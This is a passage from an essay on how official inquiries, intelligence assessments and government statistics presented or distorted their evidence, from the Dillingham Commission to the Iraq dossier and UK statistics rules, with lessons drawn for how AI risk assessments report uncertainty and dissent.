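The Commission sorted European immigrants into an "old immigration" from Britain, Ireland, Germany, Scandinavia and nearby countries, and a "new immigration" from the south and east of the continent. *Selected Articles on Immigration* (Reely, 1917) reprinted the Commission's reasons. The old immigrants had mostly come to settle, while many of the new were unskilled men who meant to save money and go home. Nearly 40% of the new immigrants went back to Europe, and about two-thirds of those stayed there. More than 35% were illiterate, compared with less than 3% of the old. A fair-minded inquiry would have reported differences this large.

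The Immigration Restriction League, a lobby that three Harvard graduates founded in 1894, was already using the division between "old" and "new" immigrants to separate good immigrants from bad when the Commission organised its work around it. As a result, the Commission's staff often compared new arrivals with people who had lived in America for decades, and they tended to attribute any differences they found to "race". The Commission described the new immigrants as "far less intelligent than the old" on the evidence that about a third of those over fourteen could not read, although illiteracy of that kind mostly reflects a lack of village schools.

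About ten years earlier, another federal inquiry, the Industrial Commission, had reached a different view of the same immigrants. Hourwich quotes its conclusion that the newer immigrants posed no more serious problems than the old, except by adding to the total.

### Findings that did not fit

Much of what the staff found was awkward for restrictionists. Courts convicted foreign-born people more often than natives, but a larger share of the foreign-born were at the ages when people commit most crimes. After adjusting for age, the Commission judged crime about equally common in both groups. It still endorsed the belief that some kinds of crime were "inherent in the Italian race".

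Few immigrants asked for charity, and those from southern and eastern Europe made up a much smaller share of charity-hospital patients than most people supposed. The Commission did find more insanity among the foreign-born than among natives, but the three nationalities most represented in its ranking of asylum patients were the Irish, Scandinavians and Germans, all from the "old" immigration.

Restrictionists also said that the newcomers undercut American wages. The Commission reported that employers did not usually hire them for less than they had paid earlier workers for the same kind of work. Jenks and Lauck wrote in *The Immigration Problem* that southern and eastern Europeans earned roughly the going rate for unskilled labour. Newcomers could still have held wages down by adding to the supply of workers, but this effect was much harder to show from a survey taken at one time.

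The most surprising result came from Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University. He measured the heads of immigrants and their children in New York, using the cephalic index, which is the width of the head as a percentage of its length. Many scientists regarded head shape as one of the most stable racial traits. In the averages King reproduces, the index for eastern European Jewish males was 2.0 points lower among those born in America than among those born abroad. For Sicilian males, it was 1.3 points higher among those born in America. The Jewish immigrants had rounder heads than the Sicilians, so the two groups were becoming more alike. The change was greater in children whose mothers had lived in America longer before the birth.

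These shifts are small, and head shape has nothing to do with whether someone will make a good citizen. But Boas had answered the racial theorists with the measurement they favoured. If even the skull changed within a generation, it was hard to argue that ancestry fixed everything else. The Commission called the result a discovery of fundamental importance but ignored it when recommending restriction. Prescott Hall, the League's secretary, conceded that he was not competent to judge Boas's results but dismissed them anyway, hinting that Boas had got the job to please the steamship companies, which profited from carrying immigrants.

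### Half an hour before the deadline

The Commission based its conclusions mainly on economics. It said that immigration had created an oversupply of unskilled labour, which kept pay and conditions from improving, and that Congress should reduce the supply. The oversupply was a factual claim for which the Commission had little evidence. The members also said they would rather see industry grow slowly, with time for newcomers to assimilate, than grow quickly on cheap labour. This was an openly stated value judgement, which data could not have refuted.

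A majority of the commissioners chose the literacy test as "the most feasible single method" of restriction. They said they most wanted to exclude men who came alone, saved money and left again, but a reading test does not identify those men.

Bennet wrote that the Commission had adopted its report within half an hour of the legal filing deadline, leaving no time for "an elaborate dissent". Printing of the volumes finished more than a year after the Commission had ceased to exist. Hourwich inferred that the members had probably seen only a summary by their staff. H. Parker Willis, the Commission's editorial adviser, admitted in January 1911 that there had been little time to summarise the data and too few trained people to interpret it. The Poor Law Commissioners had been in a similar hurry, but most of their evidence supported their views. Benton-Cohen's book on the Dillingham Commission,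 quoted in Immigration History's *Dillingham Commission Reports (1911)*, calls the Commission's recommendations "far more restrictive than its own evidence supported".

Bennet's dissent took up half a page, between a 48-page introduction and more than 800 pages of statistical tables. He wrote that, on the Commission's own data, immigrants "are not criminal, pauper, insane, or seekers of charity", and that the literacy test did not follow from the report. He objected to the method of restriction, not to restriction itself, so people exaggerate when they cite him as the honest member who rejected the whole enterprise. He had no room in half a page to take readers through the evidence, and anyone who stopped at the recommendations would have missed the dissent.

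### Hourwich checks the figures

Isaac Hourwich, a statistician and political exile from Russia, published the first edition of *Immigration and Labor* in 1912. He was not neutral either. Schacher notes in *A Contrarian Expertise* that the American Jewish Committee sponsored the book, though some of its members disliked what he wrote about unions and race. But he took his main examples from the Commission's own volumes, so readers could check them. The Commission's secretary, William W. Husband, had let him read the volumes in proof.

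Hourwich complained mainly that nearly every conclusion compared the present with the past, while the volumes contained very little about the past. The Commission wrote of new immigrants "displacing" older workers, and found it significant that Birmingham, Alabama, had lost residents born in Britain and northern Europe between 1890 and 1900. Hourwich added up the losses and got 90 people, 33 of them Swedes. Some of the 90 had presumably died rather than moved away. Over the same ten years the city gained 12,113 native-born residents and fewer than 214 people from southern and eastern Europe.

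The staff also drew conclusions about racial differences from very small numbers. At one coal company, 139 Poles and 75 Lithuanians had accidents in 1907, although the company employed slightly more Lithuanians. The Commission inferred "a real race difference" in skill and care. It also acknowledged that mine inspectors often got a victim's nationality wrong, because they had to ask his friends or his boss.

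Hourwich's best example concerns the ability to speak English. Restrictionists counted Bohemians among the desirable immigrants and Poles among the undesirable ones. In the clothing factories that the Commission studied, 56% of Bohemian and Moravian men spoke English, against 51% of Polish men. Hourwich found the numbers behind those percentages in another part of the same volume:

| Years in the United States | Bohemian and Moravian men who spoke English | Polish men who spoke English |
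| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 | 22.5% of 129 | 24.8% of 302 |
| 5 to 9 | 45.0% of 111 | 62.4% of 181 |
| 10 or more | 75.0% of 292 | 83.2% of 184 |
| All | 56.0% of 532 | 51.1% of 667 |

Poles did better than Bohemians at every length of residence. They did worse overall only because 45% of them had arrived within the past five years, compared with 24% of the Bohemians. Statisticians now call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Any comparison of "old" with "new" immigrants could mislead in the same way if it did not allow for time spent in the country.

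Hourwich was less convincing when he argued that immigration did American workers no harm. He pointed out that unemployment was lower when immigration was higher. But he also showed that immigrants came when business was good, which would produce that pattern even if they took some jobs from Americans. He had shown that the Commission failed to prove its case, but he had not proved the opposite, which is harder to do.

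Historians later came to share his view of the Commission. In her Bunk essay, Benton-Cohen credits Oscar Handlin, a leading historian of immigration, with recognising long ago that the data did not support the recommendations, which by then had been shaping the law for decades.

### From the report to the quotas

Restrictionists used the Commission's endorsement to push the literacy test through Congress. President Taft vetoed it once and President Wilson twice, but Congress overrode Wilson's second veto in 1917. The law required immigrants over sixteen to read a short passage in a language of their choice.

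Quotas were less prominent in the report, which listed them as one of seven possible restrictions. Husband later developed a detailed plan to cap each nationality's yearly admissions at 5% of its numbers in the 1910 census. Congress lowered the cap to 3% in a temporary law of 1921. In 1924 it lowered the cap to 2% and switched to the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. For a nationality with 100,000 people in the United States in 1890 and a million in 1910, Husband's plan would have allowed up to 50,000 admissions a year, the 1921 law 30,000 and the 1924 law 2,000. Husband had also included quotas for Asian countries, but Congress left these out, according to Smithsonian magazine.

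The quota idea seems to have been a by-product of the research. The Commission's most powerful members had hoped for a scientific classification that would mark southern and eastern Europeans as undesirable races. Their staff could not produce a workable one because the field reports repeatedly showed that these immigrants were often much like everyone else. Husband and other middle-ranking officials had considerable freedom in handling this problem, and national quotas emerged from their work. Quotas have an obvious appeal for restrictionists whose evidence did not support their case, since they limit a group's numbers without requiring proof that its members are unfit.

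It is unclear how much of this the report caused. Congressman Albert Johnson, a sponsor of the 1924 law, called the Commission's study the "great impetus" behind it. But Johnson stood to gain from tracing his bill to 41 volumes of official research, and his adviser on eugenics, Harry Laughlin, complained that the Commission had neglected biology. The literacy test was popular in Congress long before 1907 and would very probably have passed without the report.

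The war and the Russian Revolution probably did more than the Commission's report to bring about the quotas. In a preface written in September 1921, Hourwich explained that employers had wanted immigrant labour and had been strong enough to defeat the unions, which wanted restriction. After 1917 employers began to fear that immigrants would bring revolution, and they joined the unions in supporting restriction. This explains the timing of the quotas far better than a ten-year-old report does. The report had more influence on the form of restriction, because it made the division between old and new immigrants official and gave Husband the material for his plan. A commission appointed by President Truman recommended abolishing the national quotas, as JTA's *Truman Commission Urges Basic Revision of New Immigration Law* reported, but they lasted until 1965.

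### Why the data and the dissent did so little

Most people encountered the Commission's work through its summary. A handbook for student debaters that Reely compiled in 1915 gave ten pages to the Commission's conclusions and recommendations but left out the tables behind them. The handbook also summarized Hourwich's opposing argument, so a legislator who took Roosevelt's advice and did not go behind the report would have learned even less about the other side than the handbook's readers did.

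Hourwich's criticism was in print by 1912, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Many members of Congress wanted restriction for reasons that no statistics would have changed. Still, Hourwich needed a whole book to rework the data, while Bennet's dissent could have reached far more readers with little extra effort if he had had weeks to write it and it had appeared beside the recommendation it disputed. US intelligence agencies recorded dissents about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and those did not stop the war either. An outside reviewer who disagrees with an AI company's risk report also needs time to write a dissent before the company publishes, and space for it on the page where the company states its conclusion.

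## Intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the reforms that followed

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. Both governments had argued that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators who searched the country afterwards found little more than a small number of chemical weapons from before 1991.

The Poor Law and immigration commissions printed their evidence, so a determined critic could check their conclusions. Intelligence agencies cannot do that without exposing their sources, so in 2002 the public had to rely on summaries. American and British analysts had recorded how little they knew, but the summaries left out or softened most of these caveats. Readers of AI risk assessments have the same problem when a government keeps its test results secret or a company redacts its report.

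### From "may retain" to "beyond doubt"

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies and other senior officials, agrees on secret assessments for ministers. In September 2002 it produced its first document for the public. Tony Blair's government published this "dossier" on 24 September, when Parliament returned to debate Iraq.

Blair said he had not decided on war, but he did have a prior commitment. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), under Sir John Chilcot, quotes a note of 30 August in which Blair told his staff that he needed no convincing about Iraq and that containment "can't continue indefinitely". He thought hostile public opinion could change "with the right strategy". He announced the dossier four days later.

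Readers can compare the dossier with the secret papers behind it because of the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), an official inquiry under Lord Butler. Its members worried about quoting unfairly, so they printed long extracts from the JIC papers beside the matching parts of the dossier. The claim about chemical weapons grew firmer from March to September:

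| 2002 | Chemical weapons | Quality of the intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March, JIC paper | Iraq "may retain some stocks of chemical agents" | "Sporadic and patchy" |
| 21 August, JIC paper | Saddam would be likely to order their use in a war | JIC members "know little" about Iraq's work since late 1998 |
| 9 September, JIC paper | Iraq has a "capability", and recent intelligence indicates production | "Intelligence remains limited", and much of the paper is judgement |
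| 24 September, dossier | Iraq has "continued to produce" chemical agents | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture" |
| 24 September, Blair's foreword | Saddam has continued to produce chemical weapons | It has established this "beyond doubt" |
| 24 September, Blair in Parliament | Iraq has chemical weapons and is still producing them | "Extensive, detailed and authoritative" |

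The warnings about thin intelligence were easy to lose. Each JIC paper lists its Key Judgements on the front page, and in all three papers the warnings came later, in the body of the text. The Butler committee thought that experienced readers would have noticed them there, but someone could have copied out the main points without noticing them.

The August and September papers also differed from the dossier in purpose, because the JIC wrote them to help plan for a possible war. A commander about to send soldiers into Iraq should assume that the enemy has chemical weapons even if the evidence is weak. Officials shortened the papers' precautionary judgements for the dossier and dropped the caveats, so the judgements looked like a description of what Iraq had.

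New intelligence explains only part of the change in tone. Four reports from three sources influenced the September paper. Most informants in one report assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons but had no direct knowledge of them. Another source passed on what was "common knowledge" in his circle. One report suggested that most Iraqi leaders doubted whether they could use such weapons at all, but the JIC did not mention this, even to dismiss it.

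The government also looked for more material. In August one defence official sent extra text in reply to a "request to make the public paper more exciting". On 4 September Blair's office asked SIS, the foreign intelligence service, whether it had anything else for the dossier. A week later SIS issued a report from "a new source on trial" about current production of chemical and biological agents. The report reassured the dossier's drafters, but SIS did not show it to the weapons experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff. One of them, Dr Brian Jones, recorded his reservations about the draft dossier in a minute on 19 September, and a chemical weapons expert on his team did the same the next day. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that other members of the JIC knew of these minutes at the time. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the chain of people who had supplied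 it.

Blair's foreword went further than the dossier it introduced. The JIC had judged that Iraq was producing chemical agents, the toxic substances themselves. Blair wrote of chemical weapons, which also require shells or warheads to carry the agent, and presented the JIC's judgement as certain. Ministers saw the foreword as advocacy. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw wanted it to contain "a killer" paragraph on Saddam's defiance of the United Nations. But few readers would have realised that the foreword had less authority than the dossier itself.

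In Parliament, Blair also used the dossier selectively. He told MPs that Iraq could have a usable nuclear weapon in "a year or two" if it bought the fissile material illegally, but left out the JIC's judgement, printed in the dossier, that Iraq could not produce one while sanctions remained effective.

### The aluminium tubes

American intelligence agencies combine their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. Their estimate on Iraq is dated 1 October 2002, and its *Key Judgments* (2002) are now public. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

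Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The tubes could perhaps serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or as parts for artillery rockets. Most agencies thought the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment programme. The Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

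The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed with both conclusions. It believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but found the evidence "inadequate" to show that he had restarted a comprehensive programme. It accepted the Energy Department experts' view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought they were far more likely to be for rockets. It noted that Iraq was ordering very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that pointed to another use, and was making little effort to keep the purchases secret. INR set all this out at the end of the key judgements. In an annex, it also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

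The CIA published a shorter version on 4 October, a week before Congress voted on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). In it, the CIA wrote that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes "could be used" for enrichment. Each part of that sentence is defensible, since even INR thought Saddam wanted a bomb. The CIA added that some experts did not think the tubes were meant for enrichment, but it did not say that the sceptics included the Energy Department or explain their doubts.

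The CIA also removed words that marked statements as judgements. It changed "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas, sarin and other agents to "Baghdad has begun renewed production", according to a press report reposted by the Global Policy Forum. It dropped an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Parliament of Australia later printed the key judgements with the missing words underlined.

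President Bush had more than the public version. National Journal (2006) reported that in early October he received a one-page summary that included the two departments' view of the tubes. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004) quotes the CIA's director, George Tenet, as saying that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. Mother Jones noted that Bush still cited the tubes in his State of the Union speech three months later. The recorded dissent had reached the decision maker but did not stop him from using the claim.

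The dissents were also limited to the nuclear programme and Iraq's drones. No agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The estimate assigned high confidence to that judgement, which was wrong.

### Mistakes, pressure and presentation

Some of the blame belongs to the analysts. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). According to the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005), the committee also blamed "groupthink", which left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons. President Bush appointed a separate commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. In its 2005 *Report to the President of the United States*, the commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in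 almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons and criticised analysts for failing to make clear how much of their work rested on assumptions.

The analysts had reasons for their assumptions. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and then spent years deceiving UN inspectors. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Butler's finding that SIS had no agents with first-hand knowledge of the weapons programmes, so most of its reports were based on inference. Butler also noticed a tendency to overcorrect for earlier errors. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake.

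The British assessments relied on few sources, two of which supplied about two-thirds of the SIS reports on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons circulated in 2002. After the war, SIS checked its main sources and came to doubt several. The Butler committee noted that two other main sources, whom SIS still considered reliable, had always given a less worrying picture. If ministers had published every JIC paper in full, the public would have known about the uncertainty but would still have read that Iraq probably had the weapons.

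The inquiries mostly cleared officials of applying political pressure. The Senate committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressing analysts to change their judgements, although some Democratic members disagreed. Silberman and Robb agreed with the majority, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. Butler saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the dossier. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced its text or that anyone had improperly included intelligence in it. Lord Hutton, a judge who held an inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, had also rejected the charge of knowing distortion. He thought the JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, might have been "subconsciously influenced" by Blair's press staff, according to an article published by the British Academy.

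These findings are narrower than they sound. Hutton decided that the reliability of the intelligence lay outside his terms of reference. Bush had not authorised Silberman and Robb to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. Chilcot had served on Butler's committee, so agreement between their inquiries is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate panels would be. An inquiry that looks for improper orders will probably miss a drafter who knows what his superiors want and leaves out a caveat without being asked.

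The inquiries were harsher about how the intelligence was presented. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate committee concluded that the intelligence agencies themselves had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing caveats.

Butler judged that the dossier went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available", though not beyond them. He called it a "serious weakness" that the JIC's warnings were not clear enough, and thought that publishing the dossier in the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Chilcot went further and found that, contrary to Blair's foreword, the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or trying to develop nuclear ones. He did not question that Blair believed what he wrote, but thought the JIC should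 have corrected him. He concluded that the government had presented its judgements "with a certainty that was not justified".

The two men also differed about the dossier's purpose. Butler concluded that the government meant it to win support for a tougher policy in general, not to argue for a particular course of action. Chilcot wrote that its purpose was to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq. Chilcot's account is more plausible given Blair's note of 30 August, though disarming Iraq did not necessarily mean invading it.

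The Senate committee did not finish comparing the Bush administration's speeches with the intelligence until June 2008, five years after it began. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, it found that the intelligence did not support several specific claims about Iraq's weapons. The claims about a nuclear programme generally matched the estimate, but officials had not mentioned the disagreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes a stronger statement by the chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, who accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

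Readers can also use an inquiry's findings selectively. When the Chilcot report appeared, most observers decided it confirmed what they already believed, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry* (2016).

### The reforms one by one

The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) sets out ministers' response to the Butler report, which has the same main title. The simplest reform was an "Assessment Base" box, in which the JIC describes the extent and depth of the intelligence behind a paper. Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that every front page had carried one since July 2004, so the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence now appear beside the Key Judgements.

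Both countries also adopted fixed scales of probability words. In March 2002 the JIC wrote that Iraq "may retain" chemical agents, which is compatible with a chance of 5% or 50%. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, gives each term a range:

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
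| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, "probably" means the same as "likely". The 2002 estimate said that Saddam "probably" had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents. A reader with the table would have understood that the agencies allowed a 20–45% chance of being wrong. The agencies may have meant something stronger, but readers couldn't tell.

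Confidence is different from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who has only glanced at the coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also requires analysts to explain the basis for their confidence. This explanation matters more than the label, since the 2002 judgments about Iraq's weapons that were given with "high confidence" turned out to be wrong.

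Britain moved towards the American practice of recording dissent. The JIC now records minority views in its minutes, and when its members cannot agree, the chairman notes the disagreement on the paper itself. Defence intelligence staff had no nominated officer to take professional concerns to in 2002, but they later gained one. SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff also agreed on a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more experts.

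The British government promised that any future presentation of intelligence would "separate the Government case from the JIC assessment". Butler had suggested that ministers publish such documents in their own name, after the JIC had checked the intelligence in them. He also wanted the JIC's chairman to be "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in his last post. A chairman who hopes for promotion has a reason to please the prime minister.

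The government also created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to advise on analysts' methods, recruitment and careers, and to develop training across departments. The JIC's staff grew by about a third and gained a team to challenge draft assessments. This was a modest version of formal challenge, because the team was internal and also had to write regular papers on unstable countries and coming threats.

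Directive 203 sets many of the same standards in the United States. Besides the probability scale, it requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and say when and why a judgement has changed. If the JIC had applied the last of these rules to its paper of 9 September 2002, it would have had to explain how its judgement had changed from "may retain" to a "capability" in six months.

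The evidence that agencies adopted these reforms is stronger than the evidence that the reforms made assessments more accurate. In August 2013 David Cameron's government wanted to join military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. It published a letter from the JIC's chairman separately from its legal argument. The chairman wrote that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible, and that the JIC had high confidence in its conclusions except about the precise motive. MPs voted against action by 285 to 272. The separation worked as intended, though this was an easy test because the JIC and the government agreed.

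*Better Together* (Marcoci et al., 2019) tested whether people could reliably judge compliance with the American standards. Fifteen raters used criteria from Directive 203 to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual scores were unreliable even after training, but scores averaged over several raters were reliable. The paper recommended using at least three raters. It did not test whether reports that follow the standards are more often correct.

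### What an AI risk assessment could borrow

A company or government could adopt several of these reforms immediately, because they only change how it writes its reports. It could put a box beside its headline conclusion saying how many tests it ran, who ran them and what it did not test. It could define its probability words, state confidence separately, and print any reviewer's disagreement on the same page. It could also label worst-case estimates, so that nobody later mistakes a planning assumption for a forecast.

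To describe AI risks, the intelligence scale would need more terms for very low probabilities. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%, which is precise enough for most questions about Iraq. But a 1% chance that an AI model would help someone cause a pandemic is alarming, and assessors would need words for one in a thousand and one in a million. They would also need evidence that can distinguish between such small probabilities, which current safety tests rarely provide.

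Separating assessment from advocacy is harder inside a company. Safety staff could sign the risk assessment and executives could sign a separate document explaining why they are releasing the model, but both groups would still work for the same company. A professional body for AI evaluators, with its own training and career paths, might give safety staff some of the independence that Butler wanted for the JIC's chairman.

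The most useful rule would require press releases and executive summaries to repeat the full report's probability, confidence level and any dissent word for word. In 2002 the secret papers contained most of the necessary warnings, but officials removed them from the public versions. Under this rule, a company could still choose what to emphasise, but it could not turn "we assess" into a statement of fact.

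## Rules on publishing official statistics and government research

After the Iraq war, the British government promised to keep intelligence assessments separate from its own case for a policy. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 required a similar separation for official statistics, such as figures on crime and unemployment. A minister who controls the release of figures can publish unfavourable ones on a busy news day or hold them back until after a vote, and the Act removed most of that control. Research that departments commission has weaker protection. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, officials concealed damaging findings by leaving them in draft.

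### Fixed dates for official figures

The Act created an independent board, the UK Statistics Authority, and required it to write a Code of Practice. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), judges whether producers of official statistics follow the Code. Many producers are statisticians in government departments, so the Code has to protect them from pressure by their own ministers.

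The UK Statistics Authority released the current edition of its *Code of Practice for Statistics* in October 2025. It requires departments to announce their releases in a 12-month calendar and, where possible, give the exact date four weeks ahead. They publish at 9.30am on a weekday unless the regulator agrees to another time. The department's chief statistician approves the content and timing, including any change of date, which must be explained publicly. Ministers' comments on the figures go in a separate document.

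The public learns from the calendar that figures are coming before anyone outside government knows what they show. A department that misses its date can't pretend it had nothing to report, as Dye's managers could when they had bad news about earnings.

Parliament left ministers in control of pre-release access, which means seeing the final figures before the public does. Section 11 of the Act excludes it from the Code, so ministers set the rules by order, and according to the UK Statistics Authority they still do. Civil Service World reported that a parliamentary committee wanted to give this power to the Authority and let only a minimum number of people see figures, a few hours early. Early access gives ministers time to prepare a favourable account before their opponents can reply, though it doesn't let them change the figures. Some departments publish the names of those who get it. DCMS,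 the culture department, attaches a list to every release.

The 2025 edition also added standards for how public bodies use evidence in speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts. These standards cover research and economic modelling as well as statistics, and are also meant for ministers and their advisers. Public bodies should publish evidence before or when they use it. If somebody cites an unpublished figure, the department should publish it as soon as possible, ideally that day. Public bodies should also not cherry-pick figures, take them out of context or place "undue certainty" on them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Transition Guidance* (2025) confirms that the standards applied as soon as the new Code was published. OSR does not regulate the content of the research, but it may investigate how public bodies use it.

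### Did a public rebuke change the £350 million claim?

The regulator's most visible power is to say publicly that somebody has misused a statistic. Its best-known use of that power concerned the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A Vote Leave campaign bus carried the slogan "We send the EU £350 million a week", followed by a suggestion to fund the National Health Service (NHS) instead.

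The number was Britain's gross contribution for 2014, taken from official statistics. Britain never sent that much, because its rebate came off the bill before any money left the country. In May 2016 the Authority's chair, Sir Andrew Dilnot, said the claim was "misleading and undermines trust in official statistics", according to The Independent. In an Ipsos poll the following month, 47% of the public thought the claim was true and 39% thought it was false (What UK Thinks, 2016).

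In September 2017 Boris Johnson, by then foreign secretary, wrote in the Telegraph that Britain would "take back control of roughly £350 million per week" and that it would be a fine thing if a lot of it went to the NHS. Dilnot's successor, Sir David Norgrove (2017), wrote to him that this was "a clear misuse of official statistics". He objected that Johnson had confused gross with net contributions, and had assumed that the British government would not replace the money the EU was spending in Britain on things like farming and science.

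Johnson (2017) replied the same day and asked him to withdraw the letter. Johnson said he had written about controlling the money, not about having £350 million extra to spend. The EU decided how to use the funds it sent back to Britain, and he gave the example of £8 million he had persuaded it to spend on a London cable car. This is a fair point about EU grants, because a government can control money that it would be unwise to redirect, but it is a poor defence of counting the rebate. Johnson argued that Britain didn't control the rebate either, since the other member states had to agree to it, but Britain already had that money. Full Fact (2017) checked the claim and estimated that Britain would take back control of about £250 million a week.

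In January 2018 Johnson called the £350 million figure a "gross underestimate" and said that the gross contribution was already £362 million and would reach £438 million, according to the BBC's *£350m Brexit claim was 'too low', says Boris Johnson*. In the same interview he acknowledged that only "about half" of it might be available for public services. Norgrove (2018) contrasted this acknowledgement with the slogan on the bus.

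So Johnson kept the figure but made a weaker claim about what it could pay for. The 2017 letter probably had little to do with this change. In his Telegraph article he had already written "a lot of that money" instead of all of it, and in his reply to Norgrove he had already described about half the sum as money that the EU spent in Britain or returned as a rebate. Dilnot's criticism in 2016 may have made him more careful, but so may the many journalists and opponents who attacked the slogan.

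The public hardly changed its mind. King's College London's *Public wrong on key facts around Brexit and impact of EU membership* (2018) found that 67% of people had heard the claim. Of those, 42% believed it and 36% thought it was false. About 65% of Leave supporters in both main parties believed it, compared with 20% of Labour's Remain supporters. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because the second poll's figures on belief cover only people who had heard the claim. Still, if two years of rebukes had persuaded many people, the share who called the claim false should have risen.

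The rules on release could not have helped here, because the statisticians had published the gross figure properly and the rebate was public knowledge. The selection happened when campaigners quoted the gross figure alone. Public rebukes may still deter other ministers from making similar claims, but nobody can count how many claims they prevent.

### Sedley's search for missing research

The British government spends very roughly £2.5 billion a year on research to guide its policies. Departments do some of this research themselves and pay universities and other outside bodies for the rest. In *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) investigated how much of the outside research the public gets to see. Sir Stephen Sedley was a former Court of Appeal judge and a trustee of Sense about Science, the campaigning charity that set up the inquiry.

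His team asked all 24 ministerial departments and two agencies what research they had commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015 and what remained unpublished. Only four departments and the two agencies supplied full lists. By Sedley's count, ten departments replied that it would take too much time and money to find out. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory said it might need 160 working days. Sedley called studies "ghost research" if they vanish once the officials who commissioned them move to other jobs.

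Because there was no list to work from, Sedley turned to cases that had come to light, mostly through the press. He examined nine, including these six:

| Subject | What the research found | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage visas | Raising the minimum age to 21 would do unjustified harm to voluntary marriages | The Home Office did not publish it, so the researchers did |
| Minimum alcohol price | A minimum of 45p a unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year, and the rival policy about 15 | It came out on the day the government chose the rival policy |
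| Food banks | People often used them after a financial crisis linked to benefit changes | It came out eight months after officials approved it |
| Immigration and jobs | Little sign that migrants displaced British workers when the economy was strong | It came out two days after the BBC reported that Downing Street was blocking it |
| Drug laws in other countries | No clear link between harsh punishment and levels of drug use | A minister said that it had been ready for about three months |
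| Fracking | It contained evidence that house prices might fall | The public saw a heavily redacted version for almost a year |

Some of these delays let ministers make claims that nobody could check. In July 2013 the welfare minister Lord Freud denied that benefit reforms had driven people to food banks, while another department held an unpublished report that contradicted him. In a 2012 speech, the home secretary Theresa May said that 23 British workers would be out of a job for every hundred extra immigrants. An economist complained that she had picked one estimate out of many which, taken together, showed no significant effect. Her own officials analysed the same data, but their work was not published until March 2014.

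In the visa case, the home secretary complained of unclear terms and sampling bias in the first draft of the research, and the researchers revised it. She raised the age limit anyway in 2008. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against her because she had no robust evidence that the change would deter forced marriages.

The alcohol case is less clear. The researchers said the government had not barred them from publishing, and that they had agreed from the start to wait for its announcement. Even so, nobody outside government could weigh the evidence until ministers had decided.

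Sedley found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research" but good evidence of delay, some of it political. He thought departments probably published most external studies without undue delay. He could not estimate how often they didn't, because he knew of some famous delays but not the total number of studies. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, interpreted his findings as mainly showing disorganisation. This is probably right about most of the missing studies, but disorganisation also makes it easier for officials to bury a report deliberately, because one more missing report goes unnoticed.

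### The register he proposed, and what Britain adopted

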